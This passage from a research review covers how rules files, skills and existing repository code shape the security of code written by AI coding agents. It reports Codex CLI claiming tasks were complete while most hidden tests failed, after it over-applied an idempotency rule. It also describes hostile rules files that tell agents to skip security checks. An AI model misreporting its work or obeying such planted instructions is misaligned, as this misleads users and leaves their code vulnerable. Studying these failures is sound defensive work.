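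Several differences may explain why the agents wrote no such flaws when models in the earlier study wrote many. The tasks were small, with only about a hundred lines of existing code in each application, and their descriptions stated some of what the rules file required, such as using UTC for times. The agents could also run their code, and at least some of them used newer models. Current agents still wrote vulnerable code on Wu and colleagues' harder tasks, so the clean results don't mean that rules files have become unnecessary. Running Dhuri's three conditions on those tasks would be a far more informative test.

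### When a rule conflicts with the task

Codex CLI accounted for almost all of the fall in functional test results. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points with the rules file.

One rule covered idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. It told the agent to require a unique key from the caller in any handler that can be retried, so that a repeated payment request would not charge a customer twice. Another line told the agent to implement exactly what each task asks and nothing more. Dhuri had not noticed that these instructions could conflict.

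Codex CLI applied the idempotency rule to requests for which the tasks had not mentioned idempotency. In one application, it required an idempotency key from anyone creating an API key (a password for programs). The hidden tests never sent an idempotency key, so the application rejected their requests. The same thing happened in 6 of the 12 applications. Codex CLI wrote its own tests to match its reading of the rule, and these all passed. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

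The agent's reading was defensible, because the rule gives payment calls only as an example and another line requires the strictest interpretation of any ambiguous requirement. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading, which the other three agents shared. In practice, though, the agent's application rejects every existing client that doesn't send the key.

Farinha's requirements caused similar failures with long passwords and unexpected fields. In both studies, a model applied a sensible rule where other software expected different behavior. A rule that states where it applies, such as "require an idempotency key on routes that charge a customer", would probably prevent many of these failures.

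Codex CLI passed every test with the neutral file, which was equally long but covered other topics, so the added length did not cause its failures. But Dhuri ran each combination only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain (95% confidence interval 11 to 53 points).

### Files that discourage defensive checks

If the text of a rules file strongly affects the security of code, a file with bad advice should make the code less secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote hostile rules files that test this. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with a Qwen model, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model on 36 SecRepoBench tasks covering 12 types of flaw. Each setup ran with a milder and a more forceful version of the file.

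The share of secure solutions rose in four of the six comparisons, and the changes ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points. The researchers attribute changes of this size to chance. The forceful version was no more consistently harmful than the mild one.

The agents had clearly read the files. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one task it reported that it had added no extra checks, following the file's instructions. That solution was vulnerable, while the one written without the file was secure. The other two setups sometimes described the file as an attack in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably make their code safer.

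The experiment could only have detected a large effect, so it doesn't prove that bad advice is harmless. A model might also follow advice to add checks more readily than advice to leave them out.

### Effects on task success and cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how rules files affect aspects of a coding agent's work other than security. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written their own rules files. They ran each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of bug fixes.

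The developers' files raised the share of completed tasks by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on SWE-bench, which could also be chance. The generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files.

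*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study of two agents and three Python projects, also found no benefit for task success. It could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points.

Most of these files covered project structure, tools and style. The researchers measured whether the code worked, so they could have missed an effect on security. Gloaguen and colleagues leave security for future work. They recommend limiting rules files to instructions the agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as special conventions and requirements beyond basic function. A short list of security rules could fit that description.

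Dhuri argued in his single-answer study that general files fail because they describe how a team works rather than what must be true of the code. He meant his second study to test real agents with a file that states such requirements, but it found no genuine flaws for the file to prevent, so his argument remains unresolved. The second study did suggest that a short file may add little cost. With Claude Code, three changes to an application cost about 78 cents without a file and about 3 cents more with either the rules file or the neutral file.

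### Security skills

Many developers now distribute guidance as skills, which are folders with an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or reference documents. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the agent first sees only a short description of each skill and reads the full instructions if it chooses that skill. This keeps the context small when many skills are available.

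Evidence on agent skills for general programming is mixed. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) ran tasks with and without each of 98 public skills, in four combinations of agent and model, and found that a skill's usefulness depends on the agent and model. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) summarizes that benchmark's results as limited gains, with losses where a skill conflicted with the project. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) found that skills can use more tokens (the units of text that users pay for) without improving the result.

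The largest test of security skills measured how well an agent finds flaws, not whether it writes safe code. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, found 12,402 distinct security-related skills on three public marketplaces and tested 37 of them. Claude Code used each skill with four models to look for 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. Only 11.1% of the 14,800 runs identified the right function, statement and type of flaw. Every run used a skill, so the study doesn't show whether the skills were better than no guidance.

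Better instructions improved the results. A program revised five of the best skills using examples of flaws they had missed, and fully correct answers on 100 new flaws rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. Even the improved skills missed most of the flaws, so using a popular security skill does not replace testing the code.

### Always in the context or fetched on demand

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares giving an agent documentation for Next.js, Vercel's web framework, through a skill and through an index in AGENTS.md. A skill can help only if the agent opens it, and in 56% of cases the agent never did. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the agent succeeded on every task with the index, compared with at most 79% with the skill.

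In a smaller experiment, *mimeo* (2026) gave an agent access to skills based on the public work of well-known AI researchers. The agent opened them in only 5 of 16 runs. The paper notes that an accurate description of a researcher's interests may not look relevant to a code review. Short descriptions can also make it hard to choose the right skill. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a benchmark of 80,000 skills in which hiding the full instructions made automatic selection 37 to 44 points less accurate.

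Even after opening a skill, an agent may not follow it correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents ignored or misapplied the guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills.

The problem may be worse for security than for framework documentation. An agent that doesn't know how to use Next.js may notice that it needs help. But agents often write vulnerable code because they don't think about attackers. They then have no reason to open a security skill, so on-demand rules would be missing when they are most needed.

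Both Cisco and Farinha reduced this problem by telling the agent to look for guidance before writing code, so their results don't show what happens when a developer installs a security skill and leaves the agent to discover it. Putting a similar instruction in the main rules file is a reasonable compromise, because the reminder is always present and the details load only when needed.

Permanently loaded rules take up context space on every task, and an irrelevant rule can still change the code, as it did with Codex CLI. Marri reports that Claude complied with 96% of the principles when he included only the three to five relevant ones and 78% when he included all 15, though these figures come from a single project.

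Claude Code also loads a CLAUDE.md file from a subdirectory when the agent works there, so a project could keep its payment rules in the payments folder and its upload rules next to the upload code. The agent wouldn't have to decide whether it needs the rules, and most of them would stay out of the context for other tasks. This method only works for flaws tied to a particular part of the project, and none of these studies tested it. They also didn't load the same security rules both ways and attack the resulting code, which would be the most direct comparison of the two approaches.

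## Copied snippets and existing code compared with written rules

An agent's context can contain both a security rule and project code that conflicts with it. The rule describes what secure code should do, while an existing function is a complete implementation that already fits the project. If the function lacks a check that the rule requires, an agent that copies the function may copy the flaw too.

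Long before coding agents existed, programmers faced a similar choice between reading documentation that explained a secure method and pasting someone else's working snippet.

### Developers limited to one source of help

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment on this choice, which they first reported in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016). They gave 54 people, mostly students, four Android programming tasks, each with 20 to 30 minutes. One group could use only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with ready-made code. The second group could use only Android's official documentation, the third only two books, and the fourth any source. The instructions did not ask for secure code, but the researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to each task.

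| Source of help | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group completed 67% of its tasks, compared with 40% for the documentation group, but the Stack Overflow group's working code was much less likely to be secure. Both differences were statistically significant. The two groups each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure, because the documentation group got so little code to work. The book group produced the most solutions that were both.

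Many people in the documentation and book groups could explain the secure method but couldn't write it. One complained that they "have to match signature, but don't know syntax". Some Stack Overflow users found working code that they didn't understand. Others understood the code, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. People who could choose their own sources often read the official documentation first, then pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

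A coding agent can turn a description into code more easily than these participants could, so a written rule should help it more than the documentation helped them. But some people who knew the secure method still copied an insecure one that worked.

### Insecure snippets in published apps

For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected 4,019 security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, trained a classifier to label them secure or insecure, and searched 1.3 million Android apps for the same code. They found matching code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

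The second figure is high mostly because of one snippet, so it overstates how often copying is dangerous. Only about 30% of the snippets were insecure, but one of them appeared in 180,388 apps. It makes an app accept any server's certificate, so an attacker's server can pass as the app's own. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total. The researchers also can't prove that the code came from Stack Overflow, since Stack Overflow users and app developers could both have copied it from somewhere else.

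Some snippets had comments warning that they were insecure, including the one in 180,388 apps. Snippets with warnings turned up in more apps than those without. But the posts with warnings also had more views, and popular code attracts both comments and copies, so this doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying. If the warnings put some people off, the effect was too small to outweigh the code's popularity.

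A warning may work better when it comes with a secure alternative to copy. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) built a modified version of Stack Overflow that marks insecure encryption code, explains the problem and lists secure examples for the same purpose. If someone copies the insecure code, the rest of the page blurs and a reminder appears. Stack Overflow already had a secure example that served the same purpose for 99.37% of the insecure ones.

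Fischer and colleagues tested the modified site with 27 students, who each had an hour for five programming tasks. The 16 students who used the modified site wrote significantly more secure solutions than the 11 who used the ordinary version, and their solutions worked just as often. That group saw warnings and alternatives together, so the study can't show how much the warnings alone would have helped.

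### The same task beside secure and insecure code

A coding agent usually finds its examples in the project's own repository. The ETH Zurich study *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of the existing code.

In the first experiment, agents had 96 tasks that each involved adding a web application to a repository. The repository already contained up to five finished applications, which the new one did not depend on and the prompt did not mention. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every finished application and checked that both worked. They then ran functional tests and real attacks against the agents' code.

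The functional-and-secure rate averaged 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbors than with no neighbors, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbors. The gap between secure and insecure neighbors averaged 7.8 points and reached 12.5 points for GPT-5.6-Sol. Neighbors with flaws that could not occur in the new application had little effect, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than written worse code in general.

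The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked agents to write it again. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the repository was more secure in one than in the other. Averaged over five agents, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%.

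A task from OpenSC, a set of smart card tools, shows how closely an agent can copy. GPT-5.6-Sol had to add two bytes to the end of a stored path, and a neighboring file contained nearly the same function. When that function checked that the path had room for two more bytes, the agent copied the whole block, including the check, and the attack failed. When the researchers removed the check from the neighboring file, the agent copied the block without it, and the attack crashed the program.

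The gap was probably larger in these projects because the agents had to study the surrounding code to complete the task. The researchers also chose only vulnerabilities with similar code elsewhere in the repository, about a third of the candidates they screened. They counted a solution as successful if it built and withstood the attack, without testing whether it completed the task. The tasks make no sense without the surrounding code, so there was no neutral version, and the 35.4 points combine the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code.

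Even so, every agent showed a gap of at least 25 points. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no reliable effect on C and C++ tasks when a rules file told agents to leave out defensive checks. The agents and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that code without a check influences agents more than a written instruction to omit one.

### What instructions did to the copying

Sun and colleagues also tested whether an added instruction changed how much the agents copied. One instruction asked the agent to follow the repository's structure and code style. Another said "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." A third was a general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The table gives the difference in secure solutions between the two versions of the C and C++ repositories.

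| Added instruction | Gap, from the least to the most affected agent |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful, or the security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

Asking for consistency increased the copying. In the web application tasks, it doubled the harm from insecure neighboring code for GLM-5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and made secure neighboring code more helpful. Rules files often cover code style, and in a project with insecure code, a line such as "match the existing code" may undo part of the benefit of a security rule in the same file.

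The warning to be careful had mixed results in the web application tasks. With insecure neighbors, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the rate it had without any neighbors, helped GLM-5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6-Sol. Secure neighbors helped less with the warning than with the style instruction. The agents given the warning apparently relied less on all existing code, not just the insecure code.

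The security reminder was more useful because it also made the code more secure overall. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure solutions from 42% to 68% with the less secure example, and from 91% to 100% with the more secure one. But the agent did better with the more secure example and no reminder (91%) than with the less secure example and a reminder (68%).

### Agents often recognize the flaw they copied

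The researchers then asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ solutions for bugs. On average, the agents identified the actual flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate branch of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of the answers, the agent cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. An agent's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused its choice, but the controlled comparison points to the same cause.

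The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless someone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A rule telling the agent to review its finished code might therefore catch flaws that a rule about writing the code does not. The researchers suggest adding such a review but did not test whether the agents would fix what they found.

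### A missing check in libjpeg-turbo

An existing example can also point to a danger that the task description leaves out. libjpeg-turbo, an image library, once had a flaw in its GIF reader. The reader takes the image's width and height from the file, so an attacker could make the program divide by zero by setting either one to zero. The fix was to reject such files, as the library's readers for other formats already did.

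Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) turned this flaw into a test in *A.S.E 2.0*. GPT-5.4 had to write the part of the GIF reader that handles the dimensions, from a description that didn't mention zero. The researchers varied only which other code from the repository the model could see.

With four selections that did not include the check, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the functional tests but failed on a GIF with zero width in every run. Another selection included the reader for Targa, a different image format. GPT-5.4 copied the check from that reader, and its code was secure in every run.

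The check is so simple that GPT-5.4 could almost certainly have written it without an example. The Targa reader probably helped by prompting the model to check for zero, rather than by showing it how. A written rule such as "reject images whose width or height is zero" could have had the same effect. A vague rule such as "validate all input data" would have been less likely to. The researchers tested neither.

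The successful selection was also partly luck, because it came from a search for code similar to the unfinished function, which can just as easily find a reader without the check.

### Adding and removing single pieces of code

The libjpeg-turbo task belongs to CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 145 tasks that Yu and colleagues built from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. They annotated two kinds of existing code. A safeguard enforces a security requirement, such as a permission check, while an insecure example handles similar input without the needed safeguard. Six models wrote solutions, each in a single answer and without tools. The researchers ran functional tests and an exploit test on each solution.

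| Added to the description and unfinished file | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| Security code from another project | 56.2% | 12.9% |
| A general security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| As much of the repository as would fit | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Code that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% |
| Relevant safeguards and related code, marked by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% |

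The security code from another project served as a placebo, to test whether security-themed text improves the result just by being there. It made almost no difference. The reminder added only 1.3 points, and slightly fewer programs worked with it because some rejected harmless input.

This is a much smaller gain than most of the newer agents in Wu and colleagues' study got from a reminder. There was plenty of room for improvement, since 44.3% of the solutions written with nothing added worked but were vulnerable. However, the models could not run their code or search the repository for a project-specific fix.

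Showing the models the relevant safeguards nearly doubled how often they wrote code that was both functional and secure. Like an oracle hint, this depended on experts who already knew the vulnerability, so the result estimates how much the right code helps once someone has found it.

The researchers then used three of the models to find which pieces of code mattered. Removing one type of safeguard, such as an approved function or a permission rule, lowered the functional-and-secure rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length lowered the rate by nearly as much, so the models had benefited from the safeguard's content. Some of the lost solutions stopped working altogether, so part of the benefit was in making the code work.

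Adding one insecure example from the same project raised the share of working but vulnerable programs by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still in the context. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. A secure example therefore does not cancel out an insecure one. Larger selections of repository code tend to contain more insecure examples, which may be one reason why showing the models as much of the repository as possible did not make their code more secure.

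### Why agents miss the safeguard

An agent can search the repository for the safeguard on its own, but it often reads a lot of code without finding it. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs of Claude Code or SWE-agent on the CASE-Bench tasks. The agent read the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

About 71% of the agents' searches mentioned something related to the code's function, such as a file format, and 9% mentioned a security concept. The security share was still only 13% when it included every search with a security purpose, whatever its wording.

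Such searches tend to miss safeguards because safeguards often look nothing like the code the agent is writing. For example, a permission check may be in a central module that many pages use, but a page that does a similar job without the check looks much more relevant. The agents read an insecure example in 43% to 51% of runs on tasks where the repository contained one.

| What happened to the safeguard | Functional-and-secure rate |
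|---|---|
| The agent never saw it | 12.7% |
| The agent saw it but did not use it | 15.8% |
| The agent saw it and used it | 34.5% |

These rates don't prove that seeing the safeguard made the difference, because tasks whose safeguards were easier to find may also have been easier overall. But in 41% of the runs where the agent saw the safeguard, it did not use it, which suggests that seeing it is not enough.

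### When a rule can outweigh an example

The general instructions in these studies reduced the influence of insecure code but did not eliminate it. An insecure example probably has the most influence when the agent has to read it to do the task, its flaw could also occur in the new code, and the prompt asks for consistency.

Neither study tested a specific rule against an example that contradicts it. In the OpenSC task, such a rule might be "before adding to a path, check that it has room, even where existing code does not." The agent should be more likely to follow this rule instead of copying the existing code than if it had only a general warning about bugs, because the rule specifies the operation and the remedy and gives security priority over consistency in this case. A general warning leaves the agent to decide which parts of the existing code to distrust. An experiment would be needed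 to show whether the agent would follow the specific rule reliably.

If developers know about the insecure code, fixing it is better than writing a rule against copying it. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work. For GPT-5.6-Sol on the C and C++ tasks, replacing the less secure code helped almost twice as much as adding the reminder. A fix also protects the existing program, which a rule for new code does not.

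### Pointing to the project's own safeguard

A rule could also name the safeguard and give its location. This could help often, because in 99 of the 145 CASE-Bench tasks, the models could infer the security requirement from relevant code elsewhere in the repository, but not from the description and the unfinished file.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of adding security information automatically. CodeGuarder, the closest method in the study to a collection of written rules, supplies general security knowledge from vulnerability databases, along with code from the project. The other method traces untrusted input through the project to a sensitive operation, such as writing to a database, and shows the model the checks along the way. The table shows how often the resulting code was both functional and secure.

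| Type of flaw | Nothing added | General security knowledge | Project's checks, traced automatically | Safeguards and related code, marked by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 16.2% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Injection | 13.4% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| Access control | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 17.6% |

For memory flaws, where the same kind of check works in many programs, general knowledge did slightly better than the traced checks. It barely helped with access control, because a database of past vulnerabilities can't include the rules for who may do what in a particular project. These rates are rough because there were only 25 access control tasks, but the pattern makes sense and fits Wu and colleagues' view that some flaws depend on an unstated policy.

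OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, shows the difference well. It once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The correct permission check was in the code for another page, while similar pages had no check and the unfinished file contained a check for a different permission. Each method had 18 attempts at writing the missing code:

- With no added code, none of the solutions was secure.
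- With general security knowledge, one was secure. The others typically checked only that the user was logged in, or demanded administrator rights, which shut out the clinicians who needed access.
- With the project's checks traced automatically, six were secure.
- With the safeguards marked by experts, 12 were secure. Four others checked the permission only after the program had already processed the request.

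A useful rule for OpenEMR would name the permission, the function that checks it and a page that calls that function correctly. It would also require the check to run before the program processes the request. The rule "check permissions" leaves the agent to search for these details, often without success. The longer rule would also give the agent a secure example to copy instead of the unprotected pages.

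For access control and other flaws that depend on a project's own policy, a rule that points to the project's existing safeguard is probably the strongest kind a developer can write. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers showed the models the safeguard's code, whereas a rule would only tell an agent where to find it. The agent would still have to open the file and apply the check correctly. For common memory flaws, a rule that states the remedy may work just as well, and it does not need updating when someone renames a function.

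## Whether agents follow the rules they read, and what length does to it

A rule that names the right safeguard helps only if the agent follows it. Developers often worry that agents ignore their rules files, especially when the file is long or the agent has already written a lot of code. Researchers have tested whether agents follow their rules by examining real changes to public projects and by giving agents rules that a program can easily check.

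### Adherence in real projects

Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of rules files from public repositories and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had made while those files were in force. For each instruction whose effect should be visible in the changed files, a language model wrote ten small programs to check whether a commit had followed it. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed at least two of ten tests and its results largely matched another program's.

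Of the 2,053 instructions with results, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were either always or never followed. Agents apparently ignore certain rules consistently, so a developer who spot-checks a few rules could easily miss the ones that are never followed.

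The evidence on security rules is very limited. The researchers found 118 explicit, concrete security instructions. Of these, 99 concerned something visible in the changed files, 48 had an accepted checking program, and only 18 had a relevant commit to check. Average adherence for the 18 was 58.6%, close to the 59.8% for all instructions. With so few instructions, sampling error alone could be around 20 points in either direction, so we can't tell whether agents treat security rules differently from other rules.

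The checking programs were also unreliable. One of the researchers read 94 of them and found that 71.3% correctly tested their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rules file as a requirement, such as by requiring one particular file name, which makes adherence look too low. But 62.3% of the accepted programs reported compliance for commits that changed no relevant files. The researchers excluded commits without files of the right type, but a commit can change a Python file without touching the code that a rule is about. Any such commits that remained would make adherence look too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

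Security instructions were harder to check than most: 48.5% of them had an accepted checking program, compared with 62.9% of all instructions. Voria and colleagues don't explain the difference, but there are two likely reasons. A program can check a naming rule by looking at the names, but to check "validate all user input", it has to identify which values come from users and follow them through the project. These programs had access to only the files that the commit changed. There may also be several correct ways to validate the input, and a program that recognizes only one will report the others as violations.

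Even perfect programs couldn't show that the rules caused the behavior, because the study has no commits made without the rules. An agent that appears to follow a rule about prepared statements might have used them anyway.

### What "longer" can mean

People often say that agents stop following rules when the context gets too long. This can refer to four different things:

| What grows | Example |
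|---|---|
| The size of the rules file | A developer adds ten pages of project background |
| The number of rules | A developer adds 30 new requirements |
| The total text in the context | The agent reads large source files and test results |
| The work already done in the session | The agent has written 20 functions and starts another |

The length of a rules file and the amount of code the agent has already written often increase together, but they call for different remedies. Shortening the file won't help much if the problem is the amount of code, because a 250-line file takes up only about two to three thousand tokens, a small part of the context in a long session.

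### The size and layout of the file

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. Without this rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so McMillan could attribute its appearance to the rule.

The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. In the main part, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on five tasks in a web application template, with 50 sessions for each version of the rules file. McMillan varied the file's size, the rule's position in a 250-line file, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. He filled the longer files with material typical of real CLAUDE.md files.

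| What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | Positive evidence against an effect |
| Rule at the top, a quarter down, the middle, three quarters down or the bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | No effect detected |
| CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md added, or with two subdirectory files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | No effect detected |
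| No contradictory rule, or one in AGENTS.md | 63.7%, 64.1% | Positive evidence against an effect |

Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, because a study may be too small to find it. McMillan therefore calculated Bayes factors for file size and contradiction, which compare how likely the data are with no effect and with one. The data were about 10 times as likely with no effect for file size, and about 19 times as likely for contradiction. Under other reasonable starting assumptions, both ratios were still at least 4 to 1 for no effect.

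Position and the number of files have no such support. McMillan's claim that the study rules out effects larger than about six percentage points for either seems too strong. The largest observed differences were about six points, with a margin of error of about six points, so the true drop could be close to 12. Putting an important rule near the top of a single file may still help a little.

These results don't support Anthropic's advice to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, at least for files of up to 500 lines. But McMillan scored only one rule. With a 500-line file, an agent might add the comment just as often but miss more of the file's other instructions.

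The result for contradictory rules is surprising because AGENTS.md plainly prohibited such comments inside functions. However, the original rule, in CLAUDE.md, used the word "MUST" and came with a reason, while the contradictory one was a preference about clean code. Two equally forceful rules might interfere with each other more.

The task affected how often Claude followed the rule much more than the file did. Claude added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard page, but only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The existing sidebar code had no such comments, so it may have served as an example, as insecure code did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code.

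Adherence also varied by model and project. With the same rules file, Claude Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9% of functions, and Sonnet 4.6 added it to 56.7% in a larger application. A rule that works in one project may therefore not work as well in another.

### Many rules at once

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether models still follow rules as the number of rules grows. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as including a certain word, avoiding another, or ending with an exact sentence. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often a model followed all of them.

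| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Much of the drop in the table comes from requiring each essay to follow every rule. A model that follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of 10 rules in 82% of essays and all of 40 in only 45%. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 5's results correspond to following each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Its adherence to each rule did fall, but by far less than the scores in the table.

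How much a small drop in compliance matters depends on the rules. A developer may not notice if an agent misses one formatting rule out of 40, but a single missing permission check may be enough for an attack to succeed.

The kind of rule also matters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints of 36 types. The strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below that level at three or fewer. Each added constraint reduced compliance twice as much for constraints on an answer's structure as for constraints on its words. A model has to keep track of structural constraints as it writes. Many security rules are probably similar, because an agent has to recognize each place where a rule applies.

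Rules files typically contain enough instructions for this to be a concern. Voria and colleagues' method extracted an average of 24 instructions from each version of a file, about 14 of them explicit and concrete. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that almost all the models it tested followed fewer of their constraints once a prompt had more than 15. But those constraints all applied to the same answer, whereas a rule about file uploads usually has nothing to do with a function that formats dates. Twenty-four rules in a file may therefore be much easier for an agent to follow than 24 constraints on one answer.

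Longer lists can also create conflicts. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested lists of up to ten instructions and found that tension between them was an important reason for the decline in instruction following. Before deleting rules just to shorten the file, a developer can check for contradictions, since removing one contradictory rule may help more than removing five harmless ones.

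There is little evidence that formatting solves the problem. In Eliav's test, no model did reliably better with Markdown headings and bullets than with plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md as a user message, and Eliav's results don't suggest that this generally weakens the rules.

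### A large amount of other text

Eliav also tested how well the same models find information in a long text. He wrote a program to generate an encyclopedia of an invented universe, gave the models between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, and asked for individual facts, such as the name of a star. Because everything was invented, the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% on unformatted text but stayed above 80% in the other three formats. Depending on the format, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85% to 97% at 256,000 tokens and 67% to 87% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 90% at the longest length.

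These results suggest that current models can usually retrieve a rule from a context of ordinary size. But in the test, the models were asked directly for each fact, whereas a coding agent has to notice that a rule is relevant.

In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of extra text from that of earlier work. They turned programming tasks into conversations with three requests, then replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks. With the unrelated tasks, o4-mini produced working, secure code 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% when it received the original task in one request. When the earlier requests were part of the same job and each added a feature, the rate was 38.7%. The unrelated text did not lower the rate, but it came to only about 566 tokens, so the result is weak evidence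 about sessions that run to tens of thousands.

### Work already done in the session

McMillan's largest finding about length was that the agent became less likely to add the comment as it wrote more functions. The odds fell by about 5.6% with each additional function (an odds ratio of 0.944). At that rate, an agent that starts with 90% adherence, or odds of 9 to 1, would have odds of about 5 to 1 after ten more functions (9 × 0.944¹⁰), or 83% adherence.

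This average hides large differences between tasks. Three of McMillan's tasks involved enough functions to measure a trend:

| Task | Odds ratio per function | Adherence after ten more functions, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 1.005 | 90% |
| Reorganize the sidebar | 0.955 | 85% |
| Build the dashboard | 0.831 | 59% |

The decline was also uneven within a task. About two thirds of all sessions with the rule had at least one omission, and in those sessions the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still added the comment to 55% of the remaining functions, so it had not simply forgotten the rule.

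Adherence also depended on the kind of file. In the dashboard task, adherence in component files, which hold reusable parts of a page, was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that. In files for whole pages and layouts, it stayed high throughout. If the agent had gradually forgotten the rule, adherence should have fallen in both kinds of file. The agent may instead have treated small components as less important, or copied the form of components it had just written without the comment, but McMillan's data aren't enough to tell.

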